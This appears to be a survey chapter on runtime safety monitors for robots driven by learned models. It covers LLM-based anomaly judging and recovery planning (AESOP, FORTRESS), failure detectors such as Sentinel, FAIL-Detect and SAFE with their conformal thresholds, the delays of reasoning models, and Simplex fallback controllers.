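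On the air taxi descriptions, MPNet, an embedding model with 110 million parameters (the adjustable numbers that a network learns in training), was right 93% of the time. Mistral, with about 7 billion parameters, was right 94% of the time. GPT-4 was right 75% of the time when it answered at once and 86% when it reasoned in writing first. The embedding models could draw on a large store of the robot's past experience, which GPT-4 lacked, so the scores don't reflect ability alone. Accuracy depended on how many of the ordinary objects the store included, so more recordings of the same few objects would help little.

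Small models did less well in busier scenes. The written descriptions contained at most three objects, but images from the driving simulator could contain many more. Given perfect descriptions of these images, MPNet, a small model, caught 69% of anomalies and Mistral caught 95%, each with a false alarm rate of 5%. When the descriptions came from the object detector instead, Mistral's accuracy fell to about 70%, so most of the benefit of a better embedding model disappears if the description is wrong.

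Embedding the image directly avoids the need for a description, but a new street can then be enough to trigger an alarm. An image model called CLIP caught 86% of the anomalies with 5% false alarms when its store included ordinary images from the same roads. Without those images, its false alarm rate rose to 57%, because CLIP reacts to how a street looks as well as to what is happening in it. Mistral's rate rose only to 19% in the same test.

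### Judging whether the anomaly is dangerous

Once the fast detector raises an alarm, the slow language model receives a description of the scene and a list of possible responses. It can let the robot carry on or choose a response from the list, such as landing in a field.

For the air taxi, GPT-4 with written reasoning ordered a response to 89% of the dangerous anomalies and 10% of the harmless ones. Without written reasoning, these rates fell to 65% and 6%. The older GPT-3.5 with written reasoning had rates of 82% and 28%. On the easier warehouse set, GPT-4 made no mistakes.

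The robot responds to a dangerous anomaly only if the fast detector flags it and the slow model then judges it correctly. If the detector catches 95% of these anomalies and the slow model correctly judges 89% of those, the two together catch about 85%. The two rates come from different tests, so this figure is only an illustration. The slow model makes the system less likely to abandon its task needlessly, but it can also dismiss a danger that the detector caught.

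### Keeping escape routes open

A flying robot keeps moving while the language model generates an answer, and by the time the answer arrives, the robot may no longer be able to carry it out. AESOP's planner is designed to prevent this. Engineers first define several recovery regions, such as a landing site or a holding zone, where the robot can remain indefinitely without breaking its limits. They also choose *K*, the longest time the language model may take to answer.

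Many times a second, the planner works out a route to the goal and a route to each of the recovery regions it is keeping available. All the routes must begin with the same command, so the robot's next movement never rules out every escape. The routes to the recovery regions must also coincide for the whole of *K*. When the fast detector raises an alarm, the robot follows this shared stretch. At the end of it, the robot can still reach all of those recovery regions, and the language model's answer determines which branch it takes. If the model classifies the anomaly as harmless, the robot returns to its task.

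The robot usually slows down after an alarm, because a slower robot can keep more routes open. Similarly, the warehouse arm with the leaking bottle could move to a point from which it can reach either an empty bin or a drip tray, instead of freezing above the limescale remover.

Sinha and colleagues prove a result about this planner, their Theorem 1. Suppose the planner can find a route to at least one recovery region when the robot starts. Then three things follow:

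1. The robot always stays within its limits on position, speed and control.
2. At every moment, it can still reach at least one recovery region.
3. If the language model chooses a recovery region after an alarm, the robot arrives there within a fixed time and stays.

The fixed time is one step longer than the period over which the planner looks ahead. The proof assumes that the robot moves exactly as the planner's equations predict, that it can remain in each recovery region, and that the language model answers within *K*. The proof does not show that the answer is right. The theorem guarantees that the robot will land where the language model chooses, even if that is a field full of people. If the fast detector misses the anomaly, the robot continues with its task.

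Sinha and colleagues tested the planner in 500 simulated drone flights in which a dangerous anomaly appeared at a random moment. AESOP reached the language model's chosen recovery region every time. A planner that looked for an escape route only after the model's answer arrived succeeded in 15% of the flights. A third planner kept escape routes open before the alarm but did not account for the delay, so the drone kept flying towards its goal while waiting. The chosen region was often out of reach by the time the answer arrived, and this planner succeeded in 23% of the flights.

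The theorem predicts the 100% result, so the experiment mainly confirms that the program does what its designers intended. It also shows that the planner succeeded despite using a simplified model of the simulated drone's motion. The equations didn't fully describe a real drone's motion either, because they left out the cushion of air that forms under a drone near the ground. This air pushed the drone upwards as it approached its alternative landing site, but the drone still landed.

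In that demonstration, the drone was supposed to land on a red box. It diverted to a blue box when another drone was already on the red one, and to a holding zone when both boxes were occupied. An unfamiliar keyboard on the ground also set off the fast detector. The drone slowed down, the language model classified the keyboard as harmless, and the drone landed.

### How long the answer takes

Sinha and colleagues allowed 1.5 seconds for the language model's answer in their simulated flights, a figure they took from another team's work with GPT-4. The times they measured for the real drone's computer and its connection to OpenAI's models were quite different. The table converts each delay into the distance covered at 2.5 metres per second, the average speed in one of their simulated flights.

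| Source of delay | Mean time | Distance at 2.5 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Object detector and MPNet | 0.05 s | 0.13 m |
| Answer time allowed in simulation | 1.5 s | 3.8 m |
| GPT-3.5 with written reasoning | 3.1 s | 7.8 m |
| GPT-4 with written reasoning | 18.9 s | 47 m |

GPT-4 caught 89% of dangerous anomalies but was more than twelve times too slow for the simulation that achieved 100% recovery, where the planner looked only 4 seconds ahead. No experiment combined GPT-4's accuracy with the simulation's 1.5-second delay, so no single system was shown to achieve both results. The real drone used GPT-3.5 and flew at no more than 1 metre per second.

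AESOP would not let a drone fly on blindly for 47 metres, because the alarm makes it slow down long before the answer arrives. The stopping condition for the warehouse arm assumed that braking starts at once. With a delay *t*, a robot needs a distance of

*vt* + *v*²/(2*a*).

A robot moving at 2.5 metres per second and braking at 5 metres per second squared needs about 0.75 metres to stop if it reacts to the fast detector, but nearly 48 metres if it waits for GPT-4 before braking. The fast detector and the planner therefore have to prevent the collision, and the language model can only help decide what happens afterwards.

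Engineers could set *K* to 25 seconds, and the theorem would still hold if the planner could find suitable routes. For a drone that can hover, this mostly means a longer wait. A car travelling at 30 metres per second on a motorway would cover 567 metres in 18.9 seconds. To keep its options open for that long, it would probably have to pull over at every alarm, including false ones.

Some answers may arrive late whatever value of *K* engineers choose. For the real drone, Sinha and colleagues sent GPT-3.5 500 trial queries and set *K* at 4.3 seconds, the time within which 95% of the answers came back. About one query in 20 would take longer if conditions stayed the same, and the theorem's guarantee does not cover those cases. No answer was late in their flights, but they made only a few. The researchers do not specify what the robot should do when time runs out. A designer could name a default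 recovery region in advance, so that the drone would land if it lost its connection.

### Newer models and the same delay

Later language models are much more capable than GPT-4, but they often spend longer on written reasoning. *Foundation models on the bridge* (Christensen, Tufte and colleagues, 2025) measured both effects in an adaptation of AESOP's design for a small autonomous vessel. After an alarm, a vision-language model receives a camera image with several possible short routes drawn on it and either picks one or tells the vessel to hold its position. A human operator can take over at any time.

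The researchers used 40 harbour scenes with fires, people in the water, warning signs or the flag that means a diver is below. They added the fires and signs with an image generator. Each answer received a score from 0 to 1 for recognising the hazard, explaining why it mattered and suggesting a sensible response.

| Model and reasoning setting | Mean delay | Mean score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 5.7 s | 0.83 |
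| GPT-5, minimal | 7.1 s | 0.83 |
| GPT-5, medium | 30.0 s | 0.87 |
| GPT-5, high | 59.2 s | 0.87 |

About 50 extra seconds raised the score by about 0.04, which is within the margin of error for 40 scenes. GPT-5 scored the answers using reference answers written by people, and it may have favoured answers like its own.

The models were better at describing the danger than at choosing a route. The best setup took a majority vote of three answers from GPT-5 and needed about 16 seconds. Human raters found its chosen route acceptable in 68% of scenes, compared with 45% for always holding position and 50% for always taking the route farthest to starboard. There were so few scenes that the ranges of plausible values for these figures overlap. The models also missed small cues much more often than large ones. Nearly two-thirds of the answers about diver flags fell into the lowest-scoring quarter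 of all answers, compared with about 1% of those about fires.

A delay of 16 seconds is tolerable on a slow vessel, which would drift about 8 metres in that time at 1 knot, the speed Christensen and colleagues assumed after an alarm. They cite a study of inland vessels in which human operators could be expected to need more than 20 seconds to take control, so the model would often respond before an operator could take over.

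Delays are much more dangerous on busy streets. In *RT-Safe* (Xu, Ren and colleagues, 2026), eight recent vision-language models steered a robot through a simulated city that either paused while a model worked out its next move or kept moving. In the busiest streets, collisions rose from 3.3 per trip when the city paused to 40.7 when it kept moving. About 84% of the latter happened while the robot was waiting for an answer. The robots still reached their destinations about as often, so a test that counted only arrivals would have missed the extra collisions.

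Raising the models' reasoning effort above the default increased collisions overall. Collisions while moving fell slightly, from 6.4 to 5.9 per trip, which suggests somewhat better decisions, but collisions while waiting rose from 34.3 to 56.1. The delay of one model, Anthropic's Fable, rose from 5.8 seconds at medium effort to 51.9 seconds at the higher setting. These models were steering the robot, not monitoring it, and had no fast controller to move it out of the way while they reasoned. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about how well they would judge an anomaly, but strong evidence for having a faster system in control while they reason.

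Smaller models that could run on or near the robot avoid the network connection, but they are still far slower than an embedding model. *HazardArena* (2026) reports average delays of 1.2 seconds for a vision-language model with 3 billion parameters, 1.7 seconds for one with 7 billion and 3.0 seconds for one with 32 billion. Given both an image and text, the two larger models wrongly flagged 15% and 14% of safe scenes, so the largest model took nearly twice as long with hardly any fewer false alarms. Without the image, the rates were 30% and 25%.

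*HomeSafe-Bench* (2026) tests a fast and a slow model together on household hazards. The pair scored 24.9 on the benchmark's safety measure with an average delay of 3.1 seconds. The fast model alone took almost as long and scored 18.0, while a larger single model took about twice as long and scored 19.4. Dividing the work improved the score and added almost no delay, but three seconds is still too long to respond to a falling knife or a child reaching for a hot pan.

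### Doing the slow reasoning in advance

*Real-Time Out-of-Distribution Failure Prevention via Multi-Modal Reasoning* (Ganai, Sinha and colleagues, 2025) describes FORTRESS, a successor to AESOP that does some of the slow work of preparing its answers during normal operation, before any alarm. FORTRESS also accounts for hazards on the way to a recovery region, such as a fire or a crowd, which AESOP's planner does not consider.

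While a drone is flying normally, a vision-language model looks for possible landing places, such as empty flat roofs, and the system saves their positions. Another model lists general dangers, such as "near human" or "high temperature". The system computes an embedding for each danger and sets a separate threshold for it by measuring how close descriptions of known safe situations come to that embedding.

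When an alarm comes, the drone already has its list of landing places and dangers. It compares descriptions of the places around it with the listed dangers and plans a route that avoids any that come too close. On the drone, the comparison took 0.011 seconds and planning the route took 1.28 seconds. The queries to the large models, which took between 3.7 and 15.7 seconds each, had finished before the alarm. The system checks for dangers again when the alarm comes because a saved roof may have people on it by then.

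This preparation did not reduce accuracy in the researchers' tests with the right embedding model. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of dangerous descriptions caught and the share of safe ones passed. The best embedding model scored 97% on descriptions for boats, 90% for cars and 90% on data from a four-legged robot in a room under construction. The best of three language models that judged each description on the spot, all now old, scored 83%, 86% and 87% on the same three sets.

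But the best embedding model differed from test to test. The one that scored 97% for boats scored only 73% on the four-legged robot, where the language model scored 87%. An engineer who chose it because of the boat results would have ended up with a faster but worse monitor, and would have needed examples of danger from the new site to discover this.

Ganai and colleagues assume that a separate monitor raises the alarm, so FORTRESS removes much of the delay after detection but doesn't help with anomalies the monitor misses. The quality of its list of dangers also depends on the model that wrote it. Broad headings let a short list cover many situations. "Near human", for example, covers a person on a ladder as well as one on a roof. Chlorine from a leaking bottle would need its own heading, such as "toxic gas", and an object detector that reports the leak.

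## Monitors that recognise a robot's actions going wrong

A robot can fail in ordinary surroundings. Its gripper may move back and forth between two boxes without choosing one, or close on empty air and carry nothing to the bin. A monitor that detects unusual surroundings would miss both failures, and in Elhafsi and colleagues' block-sorting experiment such a monitor did not help predict when the arm would fail. Other monitors therefore track the robot's behaviour.

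Most of these monitors detect failure to complete a task rather than danger. *Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies* (Agia, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) counts a run as a failure if the robot has not finished its task within a time limit. By that definition, an arm that moves the leaking bleach smoothly into bin A has succeeded. A behaviour monitor may catch the slip that drops the bottle, but it is not designed to flag a harmful plan that the arm carries out well.

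### What a monitor can measure

Many robot policies plan a short sequence of movements, make the first few and then plan again. If a plan covers 16 movements and the robot makes 4 of them before replanning, the other 12 cover the same period as the first 12 of the new plan. When the policy is working well, the two plans should be roughly the same over that period. A large difference suggests that something has gone wrong.

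A monitor can also use the policy's internal activations, the numbers the network computes between receiving an image and producing a movement. These may differ between good and bad runs before the arm's motion does. Reading them requires access to the network's internals, which the supplier of a closed policy may not allow.

A monitor can use camera images and joint positions to measure how closely the current moment resembles moments from earlier successful runs. To judge progress, it needs the instruction, the time left and a longer record, such as a video of the run so far, because a gripper that keeps hovering over a box looks normal in any single image.

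### Sentinel: one fast test and one slow one

Agia and colleagues built a monitor called Sentinel, which has separate detectors for two groups of failures. A fast statistical test checks for erratic failures, in which the robot jerks between options and may hit something. A vision-language model checks for failures in which the robot moves smoothly but makes no progress, or puts an object in the wrong place without hesitating.

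The fast test has to allow for chance. Sentinel monitors diffusion policies, which start from random numbers and refine them into a plan, so the same scene can produce different plans. If an arm can go round a post on either side, one plan may go left and the next right without anything being wrong. At each step the policy therefore generates a batch of 32 or 256 plans, and the test compares the whole batch with the previous one. One of the distance measures that the researchers tried is

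(average similarity within the old batch) + (average similarity within the new batch) − 2 × (average similarity between the batches).

Suppose two plans have a similarity of 1 if they pass the post on the same side and 0 otherwise. If half the plans go left and half go right in both batches, the distance is 0.5 + 0.5 − 2 × 0.5 = 0. If the new batch settles on the left, it is 0.5 + 1 − 2 × 0.5 = 0.5. If every old plan goes left and every new one goes right, it is 1 + 1 − 0 = 2. (The real measure of similarity falls gradually as plans move apart.)

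The test adds up these distances during the run and raises an alarm when the total passes a threshold. The researchers collected 50 successful runs for each simulated task and 10 for the real robot, and set the threshold at the 95th percentile of the final totals. They discarded runs that succeeded with jittery movements, because the monitor would otherwise have treated jitter as normal.

The vision-language model receives about one video frame per second, a description of the task, the elapsed time and the time limit. It writes questions about the video, answers them, then labels the run "ok" or "failure". Sentinel raises an alarm if either detector does.

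In Close Box, two simulated arms fold the lids of a box. In Cover Object, they lay a blanket over a box. In Push Chair, a real mobile arm pushes a chair under a table. The researchers provoked failures by changing the size or position of the objects.

| Test | Fast test: failures caught / false alarms | Vision-language model | Sentinel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close Box, mainly erratic failures | 99% / 6% | 77% / 9% | 100% / 13% |
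| Close Box, mainly smooth failures | 65% / 3% | 88% / 11% | 96% / 14% |
| Cover Object, mainly smooth failures | 12% / 7% | 85% / 7% | 88% / 11% |
| Push Chair, 10 failures and 10 successes | 80% / 10% | 90% / 0% | 100% / 10% |

In Cover Object, the arms usually failed by letting go of the blanket too early. They did so smoothly, and the fast test raised an alarm for these failures hardly more often than it raised a false one. The vision-language model caught most of these failures. Pairing the detectors works because they miss different failures, but their false alarms add up.

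The false alarm rate varied widely between vision-language models. With the same basic prompt, OpenAI's GPT-4o wrongly flagged 9% of successful runs in Close Box and 95% in Cover Object, while Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrongly flagged 65% and 16%. Taking a majority vote over three prompts reduced Claude's rate in Cover Object to the 7% shown in the table. Both models are now old, but an engineer would still have to test a newer one on the intended task.

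When the researchers changed the size of the box, the fast test raised its alarms an average of 14.7 seconds into a 24-second run, and GPT-4o at 21 seconds. These times are positions in a recording, so they appear to leave out the 14 seconds that GPT-4o took on average to answer. If so, its alarm in live use would arrive about 11 seconds after the time limit. Agia and colleagues argue that smooth failures rarely need an urgent response, which is reasonable for a misplaced blanket but less so for a bottle that the arm has set down on its side.

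### Setting a threshold from 99 successful runs

Sentinel's fast test, FAIL-Detect and SAFE all set their thresholds with conformal prediction. This method uses past scores to control how often a monitor raises false alarms, whatever the scores measure. AESOP used a simpler, related method, a quantile threshold.

Suppose the warehouse arm has completed 99 successful runs. A run triggers an alarm if its score passes the threshold at any moment, so only its highest score matters. The engineer writes down the highest score from each run and sorts the 99 numbers from lowest to highest. For a false alarm rate of at most α, the threshold is the number in position

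(99 + 1) × (1 − α),

rounded up if necessary. With α = 5%, that is position 95. If the 95th number is 0.62, the monitor raises an alarm whenever a score exceeds 0.62.

Now the arm makes another successful run. If this run is like the other 99, its highest score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. It exceeds the old 95th number only if it ranks in the top five, so the chance of a false alarm is 5 in 100. Ties can only lower that chance. This holds for any distribution of scores.

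The 5% applies to a whole run, so an arm that makes 200 successful runs a day would trigger about 10 false alarms a day. The 5% is also an average over all the sets of 99 runs that the engineer might have collected. With one particular set, the long-run false alarm rate would usually lie between about 2% and 9%.

The number of runs limits how strict the guarantee can be. With 99 runs, the lowest useful α is 1%, which puts the threshold at the highest of the 99 scores. For α = 5%, the engineer needs at least 19 runs. Sentinel had only 10 runs on its real robot, so the lowest α it could guarantee was 1 in 11, or about 9%.

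The guarantee also depends on the new run being like the old ones. If someone shuffled all 100 runs, no one should be able to tell from the scores which was new. Statisticians call this exchangeability. New lighting, a worn gripper or a different brand of box could break this assumption, and the false alarm rate could then take any value.

### Why the threshold says nothing about missed failures

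The calculation uses no failed runs, so it cannot limit the miss rate. For example, an engineer could calibrate a useless monitor, which ignores the robot and draws a random number for each run, on 99 successful runs with α = 5%. The monitor would raise an alarm on 5% of runs whether they succeeded or failed, so its false alarm rate would be 5%, as the method guarantees, but it would miss 95% of failures.

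A monitor can do even worse than a random one if its score measures how much successive plans disagree. A policy that has frozen may keep producing the same plan, so failed runs may score lower than successful ones, and the monitor would then miss every failure. Sentinel's fast test performed about as well as the random monitor in Cover Object, catching 12% of failures.

Agia and colleagues acknowledge that a guarantee about detection would require failed runs as well. With 99 failed runs, an engineer could apply the same method to failures by taking the highest score from each run and setting the threshold at the fifth-lowest of these. The monitor would then miss at most 5% of new failures, if they resembled those 99. But the threshold might be so low that most successful runs would cross it too. A long period of operation without a failure can put an upper limit on the likely failure rate,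 but it doesn't show what share of failures the monitor would catch.

### FAIL-Detect: learning from successes alone

*Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (Xu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) describes FAIL-Detect, which learns a score from successful demonstrations. The paper compares several scores, and the best overall uses camera features and the robot's joint positions. A network learns to convert these observations from successful runs into noise with a known bell-shaped distribution. Unfamiliar observations tend to produce numbers further from zero than familiar ones do, so the score is the sum of the squares of the network's outputs.

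FAIL-Detect's threshold changes during the run. A score may naturally rise when the gripper closes on an object, and a fixed threshold would have to be high enough to allow for that peak, even at moments when the score should be low. The threshold at time *t* is

μ(*t*) + *h* × *s*(*t*),

where μ(*t*) is the average score of one group of successful runs at that moment, and *s*(*t*) sets how much room the threshold allows around it. A second group of successful runs determines *h*, so that a new successful run should stay below the threshold from start to finish with 95% probability.

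The researchers tested the method on four simulated tasks, such as putting a square nut on a peg, and on two real tasks for a pair of robot arms: folding a towel and cleaning up a spill. In simulation, they raised the camera 10 centimetres partway through a run. In the real tasks, they crumpled the towel and put an unfamiliar spatula beside it, or used a green towel instead of the usual white or grey one.

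The best score in each test had a balanced accuracy that averaged about 76% in simulation and 74% on the real arms. A balanced accuracy of 76% could mean catching 57% of failures with 5% false alarms, or 90% with 38% false alarms. Picking the best score for each test also makes these averages higher than an engineer could expect from one score chosen in advance.

FAIL-Detect's main score took about 0.04 seconds per step in simulation, while Sentinel's fast test took 1.45 seconds because it needed 256 plans each time. The main score also usually raised the alarm before an average successful run would have finished. Sentinel's test raised it much later in these experiments. In the square-nut task, its alarm came at step 352 on average, while successful runs averaged 151 steps. This is probably because the test compares a running total with the final totals of complete runs, so a bad run needs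 time to build up a high enough total. With a threshold that changed over time, the same test raised its alarm at step 119.

On the real arms, the false alarm guarantee did not hold when conditions changed. With thresholds set only from familiar conditions, most of the scores produced many more false alarms, and some flagged nearly every successful run. Xu and colleagues suggest that many of those successes were slow or jerky and perhaps warranted an alarm. Successful runs from the changed setting gave better thresholds, but a robot handling a green towel for the first time has no such runs. Some of the real-arm thresholds were also based on only 12 to 14 runs in the second group, too few to guarantee a 5% false alarm rate.

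The learned scores sometimes depended mainly on simple facts, such as whether the gripper was open or closed, and little on the images. Such a monitor might detect a dropped bottle but would probably miss a leaking one.

### SAFE: learning from failures as well

The policies in those two studies each performed one task. Vision-language-action models are larger robot policies that can carry out many different tasks from written instructions. These models are expected to handle unfamiliar tasks, so a monitor that treats everything unfamiliar as a failure would raise too many false alarms.

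*SAFE* (2025) describes a monitor that learns from both successful and failed runs. It feeds the activations from the policy's last layer into a network with one or two layers. In one version, this network gives each step a value between 0 and 1, and the score is the running total. Training pushes the score up throughout failed runs and down throughout successful ones. People only have to label each run as a success or a failure. The threshold changes over time, as in FAIL-Detect, and is set from successful runs of tasks that the monitor has already seen. The monitor adds less than a millisecond per step.

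The researchers tested SAFE on three policies in simulation and one on a real Franka arm. The real arm performed 13 tasks, such as closing a drawer or putting a lid on a pot, with 30 successful and 30 failed runs of each. They held back three tasks from training and repeated the test with different sets of three.

The main measure is the chance that the monitor gives a randomly chosen failed run a higher score than a randomly chosen successful one. Random guessing would achieve 50%.

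| Monitor | Tasks seen in training | New tasks |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE, average in simulation | 81% | 78% |
| Best other method, average in simulation | 81% | 74% |
| SAFE, real arm | 87% | 64% |
| Best other method, real arm | 80% | 60% |
| FAIL-Detect's main score, real arm | 64% | 52% |

SAFE did best on the new tasks, but on the real arm its lead was small and its score was not far above guessing. These percentages summarise performance across all possible thresholds, so they are not detection rates. If the scores of failed and successful runs followed bell curves of equal width, a threshold with 5% false alarms would catch about 47% of failures on the familiar real tasks and 13% on the new ones. The actual scores may be distributed differently, but a monitor that fell from 87% to 64% would probably lose most of its usefulness at low false alarm rates.

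The activations suggest why the real arm was harder to monitor. In some of the simulations, failed runs of different tasks produced similar activations, which the researchers call a "failure zone". One policy, for instance, often failed by moving the arm into strange positions. The real tasks were more varied, and a plot of their activations showed no clear separation between successful and failed runs.

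New tasks also weakened the false alarm guarantee, because the calibration runs came from different tasks. In three of the five sets of tests, SAFE raised more false alarms than the chosen α allowed. The comparison methods had the same problem.

SAFE often raised an alarm before a person watching the video thought intervention was needed. In one simulation, it flagged 40% of the failures after the first step. The arm has hardly moved by then, so the monitor is probably detecting that the policy will perform badly from this starting position, not that an action has gone wrong. Other failed runs looked fine until time ran out, and the monitors had trouble detecting those.

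### Results from 2026

SAFE's training treats every step of a failed run as a failure. If an arm picks up a carrot correctly and then drops it beside the bowl, the monitor learns that the good grip was a sign of failure. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (Park, Li and colleagues, 2026) corrects this without anyone having to mark the moment of failure. Its training compares runs in pairs and requires the highest failure score in a failed run to exceed the highest in a successful one by a set margin. It then finds the sharpest rise in score within the failed run and pushes the average score after that point above the average before it.

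Park and colleagues tested their monitor on three vision-language-action models, in simulation and on a real arm. The monitor's balanced accuracy was up to 11.7 percentage points higher than that of the best earlier monitor trained as a classifier. It was also 13.1 points more accurate than a monitor based on a vision-language model, and over 2,000 times faster. Its alarms came close to when people judged the failure had begun.

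Their comparison also shows that other methods transfer badly to new tasks. For the policy OpenVLA, the best detector of unusual activations had a balanced accuracy of 76% on familiar tasks and 64% on new ones. FAIL-Detect's main score fell from 66% to 55% (guessing would give 50%).

*VLA-FAIL* (2026) describes another monitor that needs no examples of failure. It combines a measure of unusual activations with a check that successive plans agree, and it uses only the plans that the policy has already made, which avoids generating 256 plans at every step. However, a check of this kind with one plan per step did worse than guessing on the real arm in the *SAFE* experiments, scoring 45% on familiar tasks and 38% on new ones. Sentinel compared batches of plans because a single plan may change for harmless reasons.

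### Successes or failures as training data

Learning from successes has a practical advantage because it doesn't require failed runs for training. SAFE's real-arm experiment used 390 failed runs, which is tolerable when the failure is a cup in the wrong place, but not when the robot would spill bleach into acid.

The disadvantage is that an unfamiliar situation may be harmless. In Sentinel's tests with boxes of unusual sizes, the policy succeeded 41% of the time. Three detectors that compared the robot's observations with earlier ones raised a false alarm on every one of those successes. Sentinel's fast test also learned only from successes, but it wrongly flagged just 7% of the successful runs, because it reacts only if a strange box disturbs the policy's plans, while the other three detectors react to the box itself. An engineer without failure data can therefore avoid many false alarms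 by monitoring the policy's plans as well as the scene.

Monitors that learn from failures do better on failures like those in their training data, and the results from *SAFE* and Park and colleagues suggest that they also keep an advantage on new tasks. However, *SAFE* gave failed runs to FAIL-Detect's score too, and applied it to activations instead of camera features, so its 52% doesn't measure the original method. Each team also compared its own design with its own versions of the others.

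A monitor tested on new tasks may still meet only familiar kinds of failure. An arm that has never put a marker in a cup can miss its grip or drop the marker, and the monitor will have seen both mistakes in other tasks. To test for new kinds of failure, researchers would have to leave a whole kind out of training, for example by training only on missed grips and testing on spills, which SAFE's split by task does not do. Every failure is new to monitors that learn only from successes, but in these experiments they caught failures only when the failures disturbed whatever they measured. Sentinel's two detectors cover more kinds of failure than one would, but Agia and colleagues warn that their two groups may not include every failure.

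### Recordings and robots that actually stop

None of the three main studies used an alarm to stop the robot. Agia and colleagues ran the detectors on recordings of completed runs. *SAFE* also let every run continue to the end without intervention. Xu and colleagues report when the score crossed the threshold but describe no halt.

Recordings are enough to measure detection and false alarms, because a monitor doesn't affect the robot until it raises its first alarm. But recordings can't show whether stopping the robot at that moment would have prevented damage or caused it. A monitor might correctly detect a slipping grip half a second before the bottle falls, but this helps only if the arm can do something useful in that time.

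*ActFovea* (2026) describes a monitor for vision-language-action models that also acts on its alarms. It checks whether the camera image changes as the arm's movements imply it should. If the arm has moved 10 centimetres and the picture is identical, the image is probably old. When the monitor can repair the problem, it prepares a corrected image and checks the resulting plan before accepting it. This raised the success rate by 9.8 percentage points when images arrived late and by 7 points when the arm's movements drifted from its commands. When old images kept repeating and no reliable repair was possible, the monitor started a limited fail-safe procedure in time in every trial. However, the designers had prepared for these disturbances, so the trials show that an alarm can lead to a safe response when engineers know in advance what may go wrong.

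## Stopping and switching to a safe fallback

Engineers of safety-critical machines usually decide in advance what should happen after an alarm. They choose a simple controller, work out which situations it can safely recover the machine from, and let the complicated controller run only within those situations. The best-known example is the Simplex architecture, which the computer scientist Lui Sha described in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001).

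### Using a program that nobody can verify

In *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, Sha (2008) explains the idea with two sorting programs, one slow but proven to sort correctly and the other fast but too complicated to verify. The fast program runs first and may only rearrange the items. A small verified program then checks in a single pass that the list is in order. If the list is out of order, or the fast program has not finished when a timer runs out, the slow program sorts the items instead.

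The result is always correct, whatever the fast program does, and the delay never exceeds the timer's limit plus the time needed for the check and the slow sort. Sha points out that the proof would still hold if a person did the fast sorting.

A robot's commands are harder to check than a sorted list, because often nobody can tell whether a command is the right one. Sha proposes checking whether the simple controller could still recover if the machine carried out the complicated controller's command. If so, the command is allowed; otherwise, the simple controller takes over.

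The Boeing 777 has two flight controllers of this kind. The normal one was new and performs best over a wide range of conditions. The other uses control rules from the Boeing 747, which had been in service for over 25 years when Sha wrote. The normal controller should keep the aircraft in conditions that the older rules can handle. Crenshaw (2008), in a doctoral thesis that Sha supervised, describes Simplex more broadly, as a way to combine two algorithms so that a system keeps the safety of one and gains the features of the other. This makes Simplex attractive for learned controllers. Zheng and colleagues put a Simplex layer underneath the language models and other learned parts in their proposed design.

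### The recoverable region

The recoverable region is the set of states from which the fallback can still bring the machine to safety. Its size depends on the fallback and the conditions. A vehicle travelling at 20 metres per second on a dry road, where it can brake at 5 metres per second squared, needs 20²/(2 × 5), or 40 metres, to stop. On a wet road, where it can brake at only 3 metres per second squared, it needs about 67 metres. If an obstacle is 50 metres ahead, the vehicle is inside the recoverable region only on the dry road.

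The switch has to act before the vehicle reaches the edge of the region. Suppose it checks the vehicle ten times a second, and at one check the obstacle is 40.5 metres away. The vehicle could still stop, so the switch leaves the main controller in charge. During the next tenth of a second, the main controller accelerates the vehicle at 3 metres per second squared. By the next check, the vehicle is travelling at 20.3 metres per second and needs 41.2 metres to stop, but only 38.5 metres are left. The fallback brakes as hard as it can, but the vehicle still hits the obstacle at about 5 metres per second.

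The switch should therefore have checked where the vehicle could be one step later. In a tenth of a second the vehicle can cover 2 metres and speed up by 0.3 metres per second, so the fallback has to take over if the obstacle is less than about 43.2 metres away.

Working out the region is harder for machines with more complicated motion. Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, did it for a pole that stands upright on the end of a rotating arm and falls over unless a motor keeps correcting it. Their monitor combines the angles and speeds of the pole and the arm into one number,

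*x*ᵀ*Px*,

where *x* lists the four measurements and the table of numbers *P* sets how much each of them, and each pair, counts. The result is 0 when the pole is upright and still, and the fallback can recover from any state where it is below 1. The monitor switches to the fallback at 1 and returns control to the neural network only when the number has fallen below 0.1, which prevents rapid switching back and forth.

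Nesti and colleagues left out the one-step prediction because computing time was limited and their estimate of the region was cautious. They saw no failures from this omission, but they advise other designers to take the prediction into account. They also tested states at the edge of the estimated region in simulation, varying the pendulum's properties by 5%, and the fallback recovered from all of them. They acknowledge that testing a sample of states cannot give an absolute guarantee.

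### Results with learned controllers

When someone pushed the pole hard, the neural network began to lose control of it, and the fallback brought it back to a safe state. Nesti and colleagues also tested a wheeled rover that a neural network steered along a corridor. Its fallback limits the speed to 1.5 and then 1 metre per second as the rover approaches an obstacle, and stops it when it gets closer still. A person has to acknowledge the stop before the network can drive again. When the researchers threw a cardboard box in front of the rover, the stop command came within one 0.1-second cycle of the laser scanner. In another test, a simulated attacker doubled the network's speed commands. The fallback slowed the rover near the walls, and the rover reached the end of the corridor.

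The second test also shows that the safety margins at the rover's sides relied partly on the untrusted network. Full side margins would have caused many needless stops in the two-metre-wide corridor, so the researchers made them smaller. They justified this partly by the network's normal top speed of 1 metre per second, a limit that the simulated attack removed. The rover got through that run, but the researchers did not run a worst-case test of the side margins like the one for the front.

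In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction*, Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) gave a delivery robot two fallback controllers. One drives at 1 metre per second and can recover from more situations, while the other drives at 1.5 metres per second and usually recovers sooner. The robot had to stay within 1 metre of its path, as it might on a pavement. The researchers calculated in advance which situations each controller could recover from, which took about 100 minutes per controller. They then made the main controller steer the wrong way and varied how far ahead the switch checked.

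| Look-ahead | Largest deviation, idealised simulation | Simulation with wheel slip and sensor noise | Real robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 s (one step) | 0.98 m | 3.28 m | 11.44 m |
| 0.25 s | Not tested | 1.22 m | 2.31 m |
| 0.5 s | Not tested | 0.81 m | 1.11 m |
| 0.75 s | Not tested | 0.47 m | 0.68 m |

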